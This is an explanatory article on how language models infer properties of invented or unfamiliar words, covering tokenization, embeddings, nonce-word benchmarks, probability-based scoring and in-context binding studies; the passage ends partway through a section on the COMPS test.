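# How language models infer the properties of unfamiliar words, and how to check what they infer

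## What it means for a model to infer a property of a new word

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people then use it with words that never appeared in that writing, such as product names, technical terms, slang and invented words. The model still answers questions about these words, often going beyond anything the user stated. For example, a user might write "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." and then ask "Which one of them has a flat tail?" The first two sentences don't mention tails, but a person who knows what beavers look like answers "the wug", and a language model may well do the same. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, asked twelve models questions of this kind.

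The flat tail is an unstated property of the wug, meaning that the model attributes it to the word although no text it received connects the two. The model infers the tail from the wug being a kind of beaver. Psychologists call this pattern property inheritance, because a member of a category is assumed to have the category's properties. Models also infer unstated properties from a word's spelling, the sentence around it, or scattered remarks in the training data. Some of these properties are sound, and some have no basis. Sorting them requires knowing what input a model receives when a user types "wug".

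### Tokens, pieces and embeddings

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several subword tokens. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 model families, among others, use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a toy corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The letters u and g are adjacent 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The next are "un", with 16 occurrences, and "hug", with 15. The finished tokenizer splits "bug", which is not in the corpus, into "b" and "ug". If w were added to the starting characters, it would also split "wug" into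 "w" and "ug".

Word-level vocabularies mapped every word outside their list to one shared unknown token, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains. A model would therefore have received the same input for "wug" and "dax". Byte-level byte-pair encoding starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can represent any string as tokens.

Each token has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model learned in training. For a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the embeddings form a matrix $E$ with $d$ rows and $|V|$ columns, and the model looks up a token by selecting its column. All later layers of the network compute on these vectors. During training, every word in which the token "ug" occurred helped shape that token's column. An unseen word is therefore usually a new combination of tokens whose embeddings the model has already learned.

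Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that in a model's early and middle layers, information from the first pieces of a word collects at its last piece, until the vector there represents the whole word. To test whether these vectors differ between real words and invented strings, they took 10,000 English words, made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, and ran a simple classifier on the vectors inside Llama2-7B. At layer 13 it separated words from nonwords with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the vectors carry some information about whether a string is a real word like "beaver" or an invented one like "wug", but they don't separate the two completely. When the researchers put a typo into a common word, the model's internal vector still matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. An invented word one letter away from a real one may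 therefore take on the real word's meaning.

A string can also have its own token and still be unfamiliar to the model. Developers build the tokenizer separately, usually on a smaller dataset, so some of its tokens hardly occur in the model's training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models and typically confirmed them for 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary that GPT-J uses. A string like this has its own column in the matrix, but training barely adjusted that column, and the model may respond to the string with garbled or made-up text.

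Researchers who want an input with no familiar parts have to construct one. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a study of the choice between "a" and "an", samples new vectors directly in embedding space. For Llama 3.2, the sampled vectors lie about as far from the centre of a group of real words as the real words do (1.114 against 1.111 on average). But their nearest neighbour in the vocabulary is much less similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.23 against 0.68 for real words, where 1 would mean the same direction. These vectors still carry information that affects the model's choice. The model chose "a" for almost all vectors sampled near a reference point for words that begin with a consonant, and "an" for most of those sampled near the reference point for words that begin with a vowel.

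### Why researchers invent words

A nonce word is a word that a researcher invents so that a model cannot rely on memorised facts about it. The practice is older than language models. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a "wug" and asked what two would be called, to find out whether the children had learned the plural as a rule. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the model one-line definitions of invented words such as "Gigamuru" and "farduddle" and had it use them in sentences.

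A model that correctly answers whether beavers have flat tails may be recalling a sentence from its training data. If the question is about a "wug" instead, the model must first connect that word to beavers. The property can also be invented. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are, so the model could rely only on the relation between corgis and dogs. Adding a second invented noun, such as "dax", makes the model choose which one has the flat tail, whereas with a wug alone it could simply pick the only candidate. Researchers swap the two nouns across questions so that a preference for one doesn't improve the model's score.

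The best-known nonce words have become less suitable over time. "Wug" appears on Wikipedia, and pictures usually show it as a bird, so a model may already associate the word with birds when it is tested on whether a wug has a flat tail. In *COMPS*, a test set of paired sentences about concepts and their properties, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) repeated their experiments with newly generated words. The overall results were comparable, but on average the models changed their preference on 20% of the items when only the invented word changed. Averages over thousands of questions are therefore more reliable than a single test of one word.

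### Three routes into a model

In the running example, the new word appears in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Whatever the model infers about the wug depends on the two sentences in the prompt, and none of it carries over to a new conversation without them.

A new word can also appear in the training data. In that case the weights do change, so the word's effects persist into every later conversation, and a user can't trace them to a sentence in the prompt. To test this under controlled conditions, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences about coined words, up to 100 per word, to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained small models from scratch on the result. A model trained on a sentence in which a coined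 name "is painting herself" should then prefer "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" after the same name. Ordinary nonce words would have made the count of relevant sentences unreliable, because their subword pieces occur elsewhere in the corpus and can give grammatical clues of their own. The researchers therefore used numbered artificial tags and made the tokenizer treat each tag as a single token.

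The remaining option is to add a column to the embedding matrix. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed this, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed it as neologism learning in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They train the new word's embedding on examples of some behaviour and freeze everything else, so the model's output is the same as before whenever the new word is absent. Everything the model has learned about the word is in one vector of $d$ numbers, which leaves far fewer numbers to search than the full set of weights.

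### No stored entry for a wug

Inheritance is easy to inspect in the taxonomies that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed for human memory in 1969. Each concept is a node that stores properties and has "is a" links to more general concepts. Given the first sentence of the example, a program with this design would create a node for "wug" and link it to "beaver". To answer the question about tails, it would follow the link and find "flat tail". A user could also print every property that "wug" inherits and delete one from the list.

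When a language model processes "A wug is a beaver", it computes vectors for the sentence's tokens, and these vectors influence what it produces next. It does not create a list of wugs' properties. If the user then asks which animal has a flat tail, the model may favour the answer "wug". If the user asks for the plan of an enclosure instead, the model may include a pond. Saying that the model "infers" that wugs have flat tails means that, across some range of prompts, it answers or acts as if they did.

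Unlike an entry in a table, a disposition can hold under some wordings and fail under others. Misra and colleagues found that some models, after a few worked examples, attached the property to the right invented word when completing a statement, but relied on the order in which the two words had appeared when the same content was posed as a question. What such a model "really" infers about the wug's tail has no clear meaning unless the wording of the test is specified.

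A model may still have some conceptual structure. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that behaviour resembling rules and symbols can emerge from a network that works only with numbers, and they treat the role of taxonomic relations in a model as an open question for experiment. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" inner lexicon, in which several vectors combine to represent a word and the same word may be retrievable at more than one layer. Researchers can't look up this kind of structure directly and have to reconstruct it from tests.

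### Entailed, default and unsupported inferences

The statement "a wug is a beaver" entails that a wug is an animal, meaning that if the statement is true, the conclusion must be true. The inference that a wug has a flat tail is a default, meaning that it normally holds but allows exceptions, since a beaver that has lost its tail in a trap is still a beaver. The inference that wugs live only in Norway is unsupported, because nothing in the input is evidence for it.

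The GPT-3 paper contains an example of an unsupported addition. The prompt defined a "yalubalu" as a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin, and the model wrote a sentence in which someone tries one on a trip to Africa. The definition didn't include a location, but Africa appeared earlier in the prompt, in an example about a different invented word. The addition is harmless here because the task was to make up a sentence, but the model would have no basis for answering "Africa" if asked where yalubalus grow.

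Only entailed inferences have a right answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, so test designers who want to mark answers as strictly wrong keep to them. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests what models conclude from connecting words such as "because" and "before". If Wugfest happened even before Daxday took place, then Wugfest started first, and a model that answers "Daxday" is wrong. But the paper's example "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" doesn't entail that Austin has no tall buildings. A listener will probably gather that it has none, but the speaker can add "Austin does have tall buildings, just not as many as New York" without contradiction. A model would therefore be right to be cautious and not draw the conclusion. Even linguists find it hard to tell what a sentence entails from what it only suggests. The researchers debated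 what their sentences imply about the less preferred of the two things, could not settle it, and left those questions out.

The answer key for default inferences has to come from people's judgements about what is typical, and such keys have gaps. The property data behind *COMPS* began with 123 participants who listed properties of everyday things. They listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, presumably because it was too obvious to mention, and researchers had to fill in the rest by hand. A model that attributed breathing to the other 146 animals would have been marked wrong under the original key.

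When a property is unsupported, the sensible reply is usually that one can't tell. The scoring method determines whether a test can record that reply.

### Scoring an answer

Researchers could simply read what a model writes, but free text is laborious to grade and varies from one run to the next. Many experiments use the model's probabilities instead. One method is to take a phrase that states the property and compute how probable it is after a given context. A phrase consists of several tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, so the model's probabilities for the single tokens multiply, or, on a logarithmic scale, add up:

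$$\log p(\text{phrase} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{context}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. Therefore, a wug" the four tokens of "has a flat tail" receive the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.005, and its natural logarithm is about −5.3. If the context ends in "a dax" instead and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.4, the product is 0.0008 and the logarithm is about −7.1. The first value is higher, so the model attributes the flat tail to the wug. Long or rare phrases always score low, but comparing the same phrase in two contexts removes most of that distortion. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the phrase scores higher in the correct context, by any margin, and guessing gives 50%.

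In the question format the roles are reversed: the context stays fixed, and the researcher compares the probabilities of the possible answers, "wug" and "dax". For yes-or-no questions, Rodriguez and colleagues compute a relative probability, which is the probability of one answer divided by the summed probabilities of the allowed answers:

$$P_{\text{rel}}(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

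If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.10, the relative probability of "Yes" is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. A vocabulary may contain "Yes" twice, with and without a space in front, so the researchers take the larger of the two values. They also check whether a model tends to answer "Yes" whatever the question by asking about a different invented property from the one they introduced, for which the correct answer is always "No".

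The division discards how much probability went to tokens other than "Yes" and "No". In the example, that was 0.60, but a model with 0.003 for "Yes" and 0.001 for "No" would also score 0.75, though it would rarely give either answer. This matters most for unsupported properties. Asked whether wugs live only in Norway, a model might put 0.90 on the first word of "I don't know", 0.05 on "No" and 0.01 on "Yes". If "Yes" and "No" are the only allowed answers, the relative probability of "No" is 0.83, so the experimenter records a confident denial.

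## Inferences from the word's form and from the sentence around it

When a prompt contains a new word and no information about it, the word's spelling is the model's only evidence of what it means. A reader of English will guess that a "wugist" is a person and that "wugism" is a doctrine or a practice, because "-ist" and "-ism" have those meanings in many familiar words. Smaller patterns can also suggest a meaning. "Glow", "glitter" and "gloss" all have to do with light, although "gl" is not a prefix or a root. Linguists call such a cluster a phonestheme. It is weak evidence, since "glove" and "glue" also begin with "gl".

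People rely on these patterns when they interpret nonce words, which psychologists often call pseudowords. De Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) found that people's definitions of these words follow statistical regularities between form and meaning in the surrounding language.

A language model has access to the patterns only through its tokens. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", so the cluster has its own vector, but it splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen" and keeps "glass" whole. The invented Italian word "mesetta" becomes "mes" and "etta", and "-etta" is a real Italian diminutive. "Silargloipe" becomes "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a recognisable clue. The split can also hide a clue that a reader would notice. Chen and colleagues cite work by David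 Haslett in which a model judged the French verb form "entrons" to be unlike "portons" and "sortons". All three end in "-ons", but the tokenizer had absorbed the ending of "entrons" into the token "rons".

When a familiar affix does survive, a model may rely on it too much. According to *How to deal with the unknown*, ChatGPT gave largely sensible definitions of new words derived from existing ones. But its judgements of how meaningful such words were depended mostly on the affix and hardly on whether the affix made sense with the rest of the word. These judgements didn't match people's ratings well, and an older, much simpler model predicted those ratings better.

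### GPT-3's invented dictionary

In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) studied what GPT-3 does with words that have no meaning. They trained a small network on the letter sequences of English words and sampled new strings from it. They then gave GPT-3 each string with a part of speech and a dash, like the start of a dictionary entry, and let it continue. GPT-3 received "perdetry" as the tokens "per" and "detry", and defined it as "an instance of inventing words, esp. as a hobby". After some filtering and light editing, they had 146 invented words with definitions.

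To test whether the definitions suited the words, they showed people two words and two definitions and asked which definition belonged to which word. When both words were invented, participants chose GPT-3's pairing for 70.7% of the noun pairs, 64.3% of the adjective pairs and 59.8% of the verb pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figures were only 5 to 9 points higher for pairs of rare but real words with dictionary definitions.

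Suffixes might explain this result, because anyone can match a word in "-ist" with a definition that begins "a person who". To check, the researchers measured how strongly GPT-3 itself preferred its pairing. For words $w_1$ and $w_2$ with definitions $d_1$ and $d_2$, they computed a difference in log-likelihood:

$$\text{LLD}(w_1, w_2) = \log \frac{p(d_2 \mid w_1)\, p(d_1 \mid w_2)}{p(d_1 \mid w_1)\, p(d_2 \mid w_2)}$$

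The numerator is the probability of the swapped definitions and the denominator is the probability of the original ones, so a large negative value means that GPT-3 assigns a much higher probability to its own pairing. One pair with a value of −33.3 contains "calcanism", which GPT-3 defined as the study of lava and volcanic ash, perhaps because the word resembles "volcanism". The pair "prosemer" (a vessel with rough edges) and "drobbler" (a person who enjoys listening to music) has a value of −9.4. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3 still assigns its own pairing about 12,000 times the probability of the swap. Pairs with values between −10 and 10 rarely contain a revealing suffix, and people tended to choose GPT-3's pairing for these too, but less confidently.

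So people and GPT-3 share some associations with letter patterns, but the inference that drobblers like music is still unsupported. The format also made GPT-3 more likely to invent something, since dictionary entries don't normally continue with "this word does not exist". The later section on terms that refer to nothing covers when models should decline to define a term.

Malkin and colleagues also compared GPT-3's definitions of 20 words from an online dictionary of coined terms with the coiners' own. Asked to choose between the two, 25 people preferred GPT-3's in 40% of cases. One of its most popular definitions described "backmasking" as disguising messages in recordings. But "backmasking" is also an established term for hiding reversed messages in music, so GPT-3 had probably memorized its meaning.

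### Valence in the vectors and meaning in the choices

The findings of two newer studies appear to conflict on how much meaning models infer from a word's form. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, studied valence (how positive or negative a word seems) in 1,500 English nonce words that people had already rated. They fitted a regression that predicts the valence of more than 13,000 real words from their embeddings, then applied it to the average of each nonce word's token embeddings. The correlation between the predictions and the human ratings ranged from 0.33 for GPT-2 Medium to 0.41 for Llama 3.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking.

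The embeddings therefore contain some information about how pleasant a nonce word seems to people, but most of it may come from single letters. A regression given only the count of each letter in the word also reached 0.41. Some nonce words, such as "toutured", are so close to a real word that people may have rated the real word ("tortured") instead. When Waal and Cassani kept only 309 words without such a close neighbour, letter counts reached 0.55 and the best language model reached 0.39. The models did better only in finer comparisons, such as ranking the most negative quarter of the words, where Llama 3.2 reached 0.30 and letter counts reached 0.19.

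Chen and colleagues asked models to choose an answer instead of examining the models' vectors. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two nonce words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. Another 60 people saw a nonce word, such as "troganerio", and chose which of two real words, "plotone" (platoon) or "assessore" (councillor), was closer in meaning. The researchers gave the same items to GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch with Italian as a primary language.

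When both options were nonce words, the models agreed with individual participants 48.5% to 58.8% of the time. Only Minerva reliably exceeded chance, and only with one of two prompts. FastText, an older model that represents a string by all its overlapping letter sequences, reached 66.3%. When the options were real words, the four larger models did somewhat better, with up to 59.7% agreement, compared with 58.1% for fastText. Minerva fell to chance or below. Telling a model to answer with a native speaker's intuition made no significant difference.

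The participants often disagreed with one another, so these percentages should be compared with a limit below 100%. Chen and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.87 bits per item, where 0 means that everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore agree with at most about 71% of individual choices. FastText comes close to that limit, but it had an advantage because the original experimenters had used it to decide which option counted as related. The language models gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16% to 60% of the items, depending on the model and the prompt. Random guessing between the two options would do so on 25% of them.

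The two studies are compatible, because a model can hold information in its vectors that doesn't affect its answers. Waal and Cassani showed that a regression can extract a weak signal about one property, valence, from the vectors that enter a model. Chen and colleagues showed that models make little use of form when choosing between meanings. The studies also differ in language and in the models they tested, and neither ran the other's task, so it's impossible to tell from these results which difference matters most. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenization hides many of the patterns and that Italian is too rare in mostly English training data. All their models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

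### New words that have a right answer

A neologism is a new word that people use, so unlike "drobbler" it has a meaning that a model can get wrong. Many Chinese neologisms encode another phrase by a rule. The number "886", read aloud in Mandarin, sounds like a phrase for "bye-bye". The letters "yyds" are the initials of "yong yuan de shen", meaning "forever legendary". Some writers split a character into its visual parts and write each part as a separate character. A reader who knows the rule can often recover the phrase, so the form of these words is much better evidence of their meaning than the form of an arbitrary string would be.

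*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could define 4,759 Chinese neologisms, of these and other kinds, without any context. Another language model graded the definitions and agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% correctly and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%, while most of the openly available models scored below 40%. Kimi-K2.5 led GPT-5.1 by more on abbreviations like "yyds", with 77% correct against 47%.

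The researchers then asked the models for the original phrase behind each neologism. For words that replace characters with similar-sounding ones, they also supplied an example sentence. Among the words of this kind that each model had defined correctly, Kimi-K2.5 failed to produce the phrase for 27.9% and Gemma 3 27B for 54.1%. The models most often gave a paraphrase instead. For instance, the neologism 石乐志 sounds like 失了智, "to lose one's wits". Kimi-K2.5 identified this phrase when it defined the word, but answered 失智 ("dementia") when asked for the phrase itself.

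Zhao and colleagues think that models mostly see neologisms in use, without an explanation of their origin. If so, a model can learn what "886" means without decoding its sound. The test can't distinguish recalling a meaning from working it out, because the words come from public websites that may also be in the training data. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, which some of them can produce and which may well help in decoding a pun.

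### When the sentence outweighs the word

New words usually appear in a sentence. Waal and Cassani put 51 of their nonce words into 100 sentences that ranged from very negative to very positive, and used the same regression to measure how each word's predicted valence changed. In GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and a multilingual version of BERT, an older model from Google, the sentence almost entirely determined the change. Any nonce word became more negative in a negative sentence and more positive in a positive one. In RoBERTa, the word's own valence still had an influence.

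The word affected the sentence too. In most of the models, a nonce word that people find unpleasant, such as "puyfred", made the vector of a cheerful sentence slightly more negative than a nicer-sounding one did. Waal and Cassani point out that companies could exploit this when naming products, and that models may treat people's names differently for the same reason.

### What "because" and "although" reveal about a wug

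A sentence can also convey much more specific properties than a mood. The WUGNECTIVES test, which Brubaker and colleagues built around connecting words, contains utterances such as "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." The question is then whether wugs are leafy vegetables. The sentence doesn't contain the answer directly, but a listener can work it out in a few steps:

1. "Because" presents the love of leafy vegetables as the reason for the preference.
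2. That love is a reason to prefer wugs if wugs are leafy vegetables.
3. So wugs are leafy vegetables.

"Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion but takes an extra step. "Although" signals that the preference is unexpected given the first half of the sentence. We expect someone who hates leafy vegetables to avoid them, so the preference is surprising only if wugs are leafy vegetables. Swapping "love" and "hate" reverses the conclusion in both examples.

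| Beginning of the sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer from "love" or "hate" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables | Yes | Yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables | No | No |
| Although I love leafy vegetables | No | Yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables | Yes | No |

A model could ignore the connecting word and answer "Yes" after "love" and "No" after "hate". It would then get every "because" sentence right and every "although" sentence wrong.

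Brubaker and colleagues wrote 740 utterances using 41 connecting words and put each into 12 prompts that phrase the question differently, for 8,880 test items. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,140 utterances, so the number of each type is uncertain. They tested 17 open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (weights). Every item has two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

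Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance on causal words such as "because" and "so", but only one exceeded 75% on both causal types in the test. Phrases that introduce an example were harder. A model should conclude from "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" that daxes are wugs. Average accuracy was 63% for "for example" and 53% for "for instance", and most models other than the larger Qwen-2.5 ones were at chance.

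Scores on the order of events varied widely and are difficult to interpret. A model that simply names the first event in the sentence gets 92.5% right for words such as "then" and "before", but 56.4% for words such as "after" and "once". A high score on the first group alone is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the connecting words.

Every model performed at chance on concessive words such as "although", "even though" and "despite that". Many scored below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. One would expect this pattern from models that answer from "love" and "hate" alone, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. A word's frequency in web text didn't predict the models' accuracy on it. Larger models were no better overall, and neither were models with instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.

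Training for reasoning did help. One of the 17 models was a version of Qwen-2.5-14B whose developers had trained it further on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. It reached 82% on words that introduce examples and was the model that exceeded 75% on causal words. The researchers estimated that it was about 6 points more accurate than the base version and 8 points more accurate than the instruction-tuned version, though it still did poorly on concession. The comparison is uneven because this model wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the researchers read the other models' answers directly from their probabilities.

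They then replaced the nonce words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Accuracy rose, though least on concessive sentences, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. A model that learned in training that mangos are fruits can answer correctly without using the rest of the sentence, so the improvement with size probably reflects knowledge of the world more than an ability to interpret "because".

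### Are these inferences really entailments?

Brubaker and colleagues treat these conclusions as entailments by assuming that the speaker is cooperative and knows what the nonce words mean, and that each property either applies or doesn't. They acknowledge that some contexts could weaken the inferences, and that concessive sentences in particular have indirect readings under which the conclusion doesn't follow.

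In one such context, wugs and daxes are salad dressings, and someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." She isn't contradicting herself, so strictly the conclusion is a default. Some of the time items are open to the same objection. The test treats "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" as entailing that Daxday started first, but "the picnic took place even though it rained" can be true if the rain began halfway through the picnic. The best models did worse on "even though" than on other words in this group, and some of that difference may come from the answer key.

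The assumption matters most for the result on concession. A model that treats nothing as certain to follow from these sentences has to answer "No" to "Can we conclude from this that wugs are leafy vegetables?" If it did so every time, it would match the answer key only on the "No" items and score about 50%. Accuracy at chance could therefore mean confusion or consistent caution. Scores well below 50% are harder to explain by caution, since they require a model to get the direction of the inference wrong. Separating confusion from caution requires knowing the share of "Yes" answers or offering a third option such as "can't tell".

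If a model concludes that wugs are leafy vegetables, it may then assume that they are green and edible. This second inference is inheritance from a category, which the next section covers.

### Grammatical properties

A sentence can reveal how a word behaves grammatically even when it gives almost no hint of what the word means. An English speaker who reads "It blorked that" can tell that "blork" is a verb that takes an object, and can infer that "That was blorked by it" is also correct English. Wilson and Frank (2026) tested this inference from active to passive in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*.

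People dragged nouns into blanks in 12 active sentences and received feedback, learning which nouns could be the subject of "blorked" and which could be its object. They then filled the blanks in new sentences, some of them passive. The researchers taught the same pattern to several small models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters each, by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on sentences containing "blorked".

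In one experiment, all the subjects were white things and all the objects were red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. People were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones, but the models were less accurate on the passives. The models were also less accurate on passives when the subjects were buildings and the objects were vehicles, a combination that fits a few uncommon verbs such as "house" and "shelter". Wilson and Frank report that the models succeeded only when the new verb could have a meaning like that of an existing verb. For example, when the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, "blork" could mean something like "drink". These models seem to transfer the grammar of a familiar verb along with its meaning. The experiment can't show how heavily larger models depend on this transfer, or how a model would handle "blorked" in a prompt without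 additional training.

### Is a fake crowd a crowd?

A phrase can be new although both of its words are familiar. A yellow flower is a flower, but a counterfeit dollar bill isn't a dollar bill, and a fake crowd may or may not be a crowd. Most people would say that it is if it consists of paid actors, but probably not if it consists of painted dummies. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, compared how people and models judge such phrases on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

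The researchers tested 28 phrases with short stories that settled the answer one way or the other. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral chose the intended answer about as often as people did, and smaller models were less reliable. To check whether the models were recalling earlier uses, the researchers searched for the phrases in a large collection of web text, which stood in for the undisclosed training data. Almost all the models did as well on phrases missing from that collection as on common ones, so they were probably working out the answer from the parts of each phrase. Only six of the 28 phrases were missing, but the same pattern appeared in a larger set without stories, where 180 of 798 phrases were missing.

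Without a story, there is often no single correct answer. Ross and colleagues therefore compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ is the share of people who choose answer $i$ and $Q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

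The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If half of the people answer "definitely yes" and half "definitely not", while the model puts all its probability on "definitely yes", the divergence is about 0.31. The researchers counted a divergence of up to 0.25 as reasonably close to people, so this model would fail on that phrase. Llama 3 70B, the best model on this measure, passed for 75.3% of the 798 phrases.

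"Homemade cat" was one of Llama 3 70B's clearest failures. People's answers were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", presumably because many of them imagined a toy. The model put nearly all its probability on "definitely yes", and the divergence was 1.00. When it first wrote 12 stories about a homemade cat and then judged the phrase within each, the divergence fell to 0.33. The stories were mostly about knitted or cardboard cats, so the model could describe the right kind of object, but its direct answers didn't reflect this. Over all the phrases, however, writing stories first lowered the share of close matches to 61.4%.

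### Words explained in the prompt

A user can avoid much of this guesswork by explaining the word. Explanations also matter for ordinary vocabulary, because words keep changing after a model's training ends, which makes the model less accurate on later text. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed testing whether a model can learn a new word from a definition or examples in the prompt, without retraining.

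Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on more recent models. They took the 1,058 Chinese neologisms that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define, and gave the models example sentences for each word. The models correctly defined between 37% and 50% of these words when given one sentence, and between 53% and 67% when given three. Another language model had written the sentences after being shown the correct definitions, so they may reveal more about a word's meaning than the sentences people normally encounter.

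Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the necessary knowledge and needed context to activate it. The figures fit equally well with the models having no prior information about the word and inferring its meaning from the sentence. Replacing each neologism with a nonce word in the same sentences would distinguish between the two explanations.

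## Inheriting properties from a named category

One of the shortest ways to explain a new word is to name its category. "A wug is a beaver" lets a model apply what it has learned about beavers to wugs. If the prompt also includes "A dax is a gorilla", the model needs two steps to work out which of them has a flat tail. It has to bind each new word to its category, then retrieve the fact that beavers have flat tails and attribute that property to the wug. The prompt contains the information needed for the first step, but the second depends on knowledge from training.

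### Binding and retrieving

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding on its own. They used prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", where the answer is in the text. To see how a model finds it, they ran the model on two prompts and copied the vector at the last token from one run into the other. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. When the vector from the second run replaces the one in the first, the new answer reveals what the vector contained:

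- "Jam" means that it contained a position, because jam is in the second clause of the first prompt.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name "Ann".
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the answer.

The nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of all three. In a list of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer for clauses near the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour for those in the middle. Earlier studies found that position explains the answers well when there are two or three clauses, and the wug prompt has two. Using position in this way is legitimate because the model first finds the clause that mentions pie and then takes the name from it, unlike the shortcut of always choosing the first name, whatever the question.

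Binding is less reliable when the model must also take a second reasoning step. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models the two facts needed to name A's grandchild, such as that A is the father of B and B is the father of C. Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could name the grandchild when the prompt described only that family, but guessed between the two families when it also described a second, unrelated one.

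The researchers trained a three-layer network on a similar task to find out why. The network first learned to recognise which items came at the end of a chain, but not which chain the question was about, so it guessed among those items. After about 800 training steps, it abruptly learned to look up the first link and use the result to look up the second. The large models needed only a few steps of fine-tuning to ignore the unrelated family.

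*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years and who else was born in the same year as each of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would give 33% accuracy, and the best models reached about 50%.

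### The COMPS test

In *COMPS*, Misra and colleagues tested the two steps with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. The set begins with 49,280 pairs about familiar things, such as "A beaver has a flat tail" and "A gorilla has a flat tail". A model passes a pair if it gives the property a higher probability after the thing that has it.

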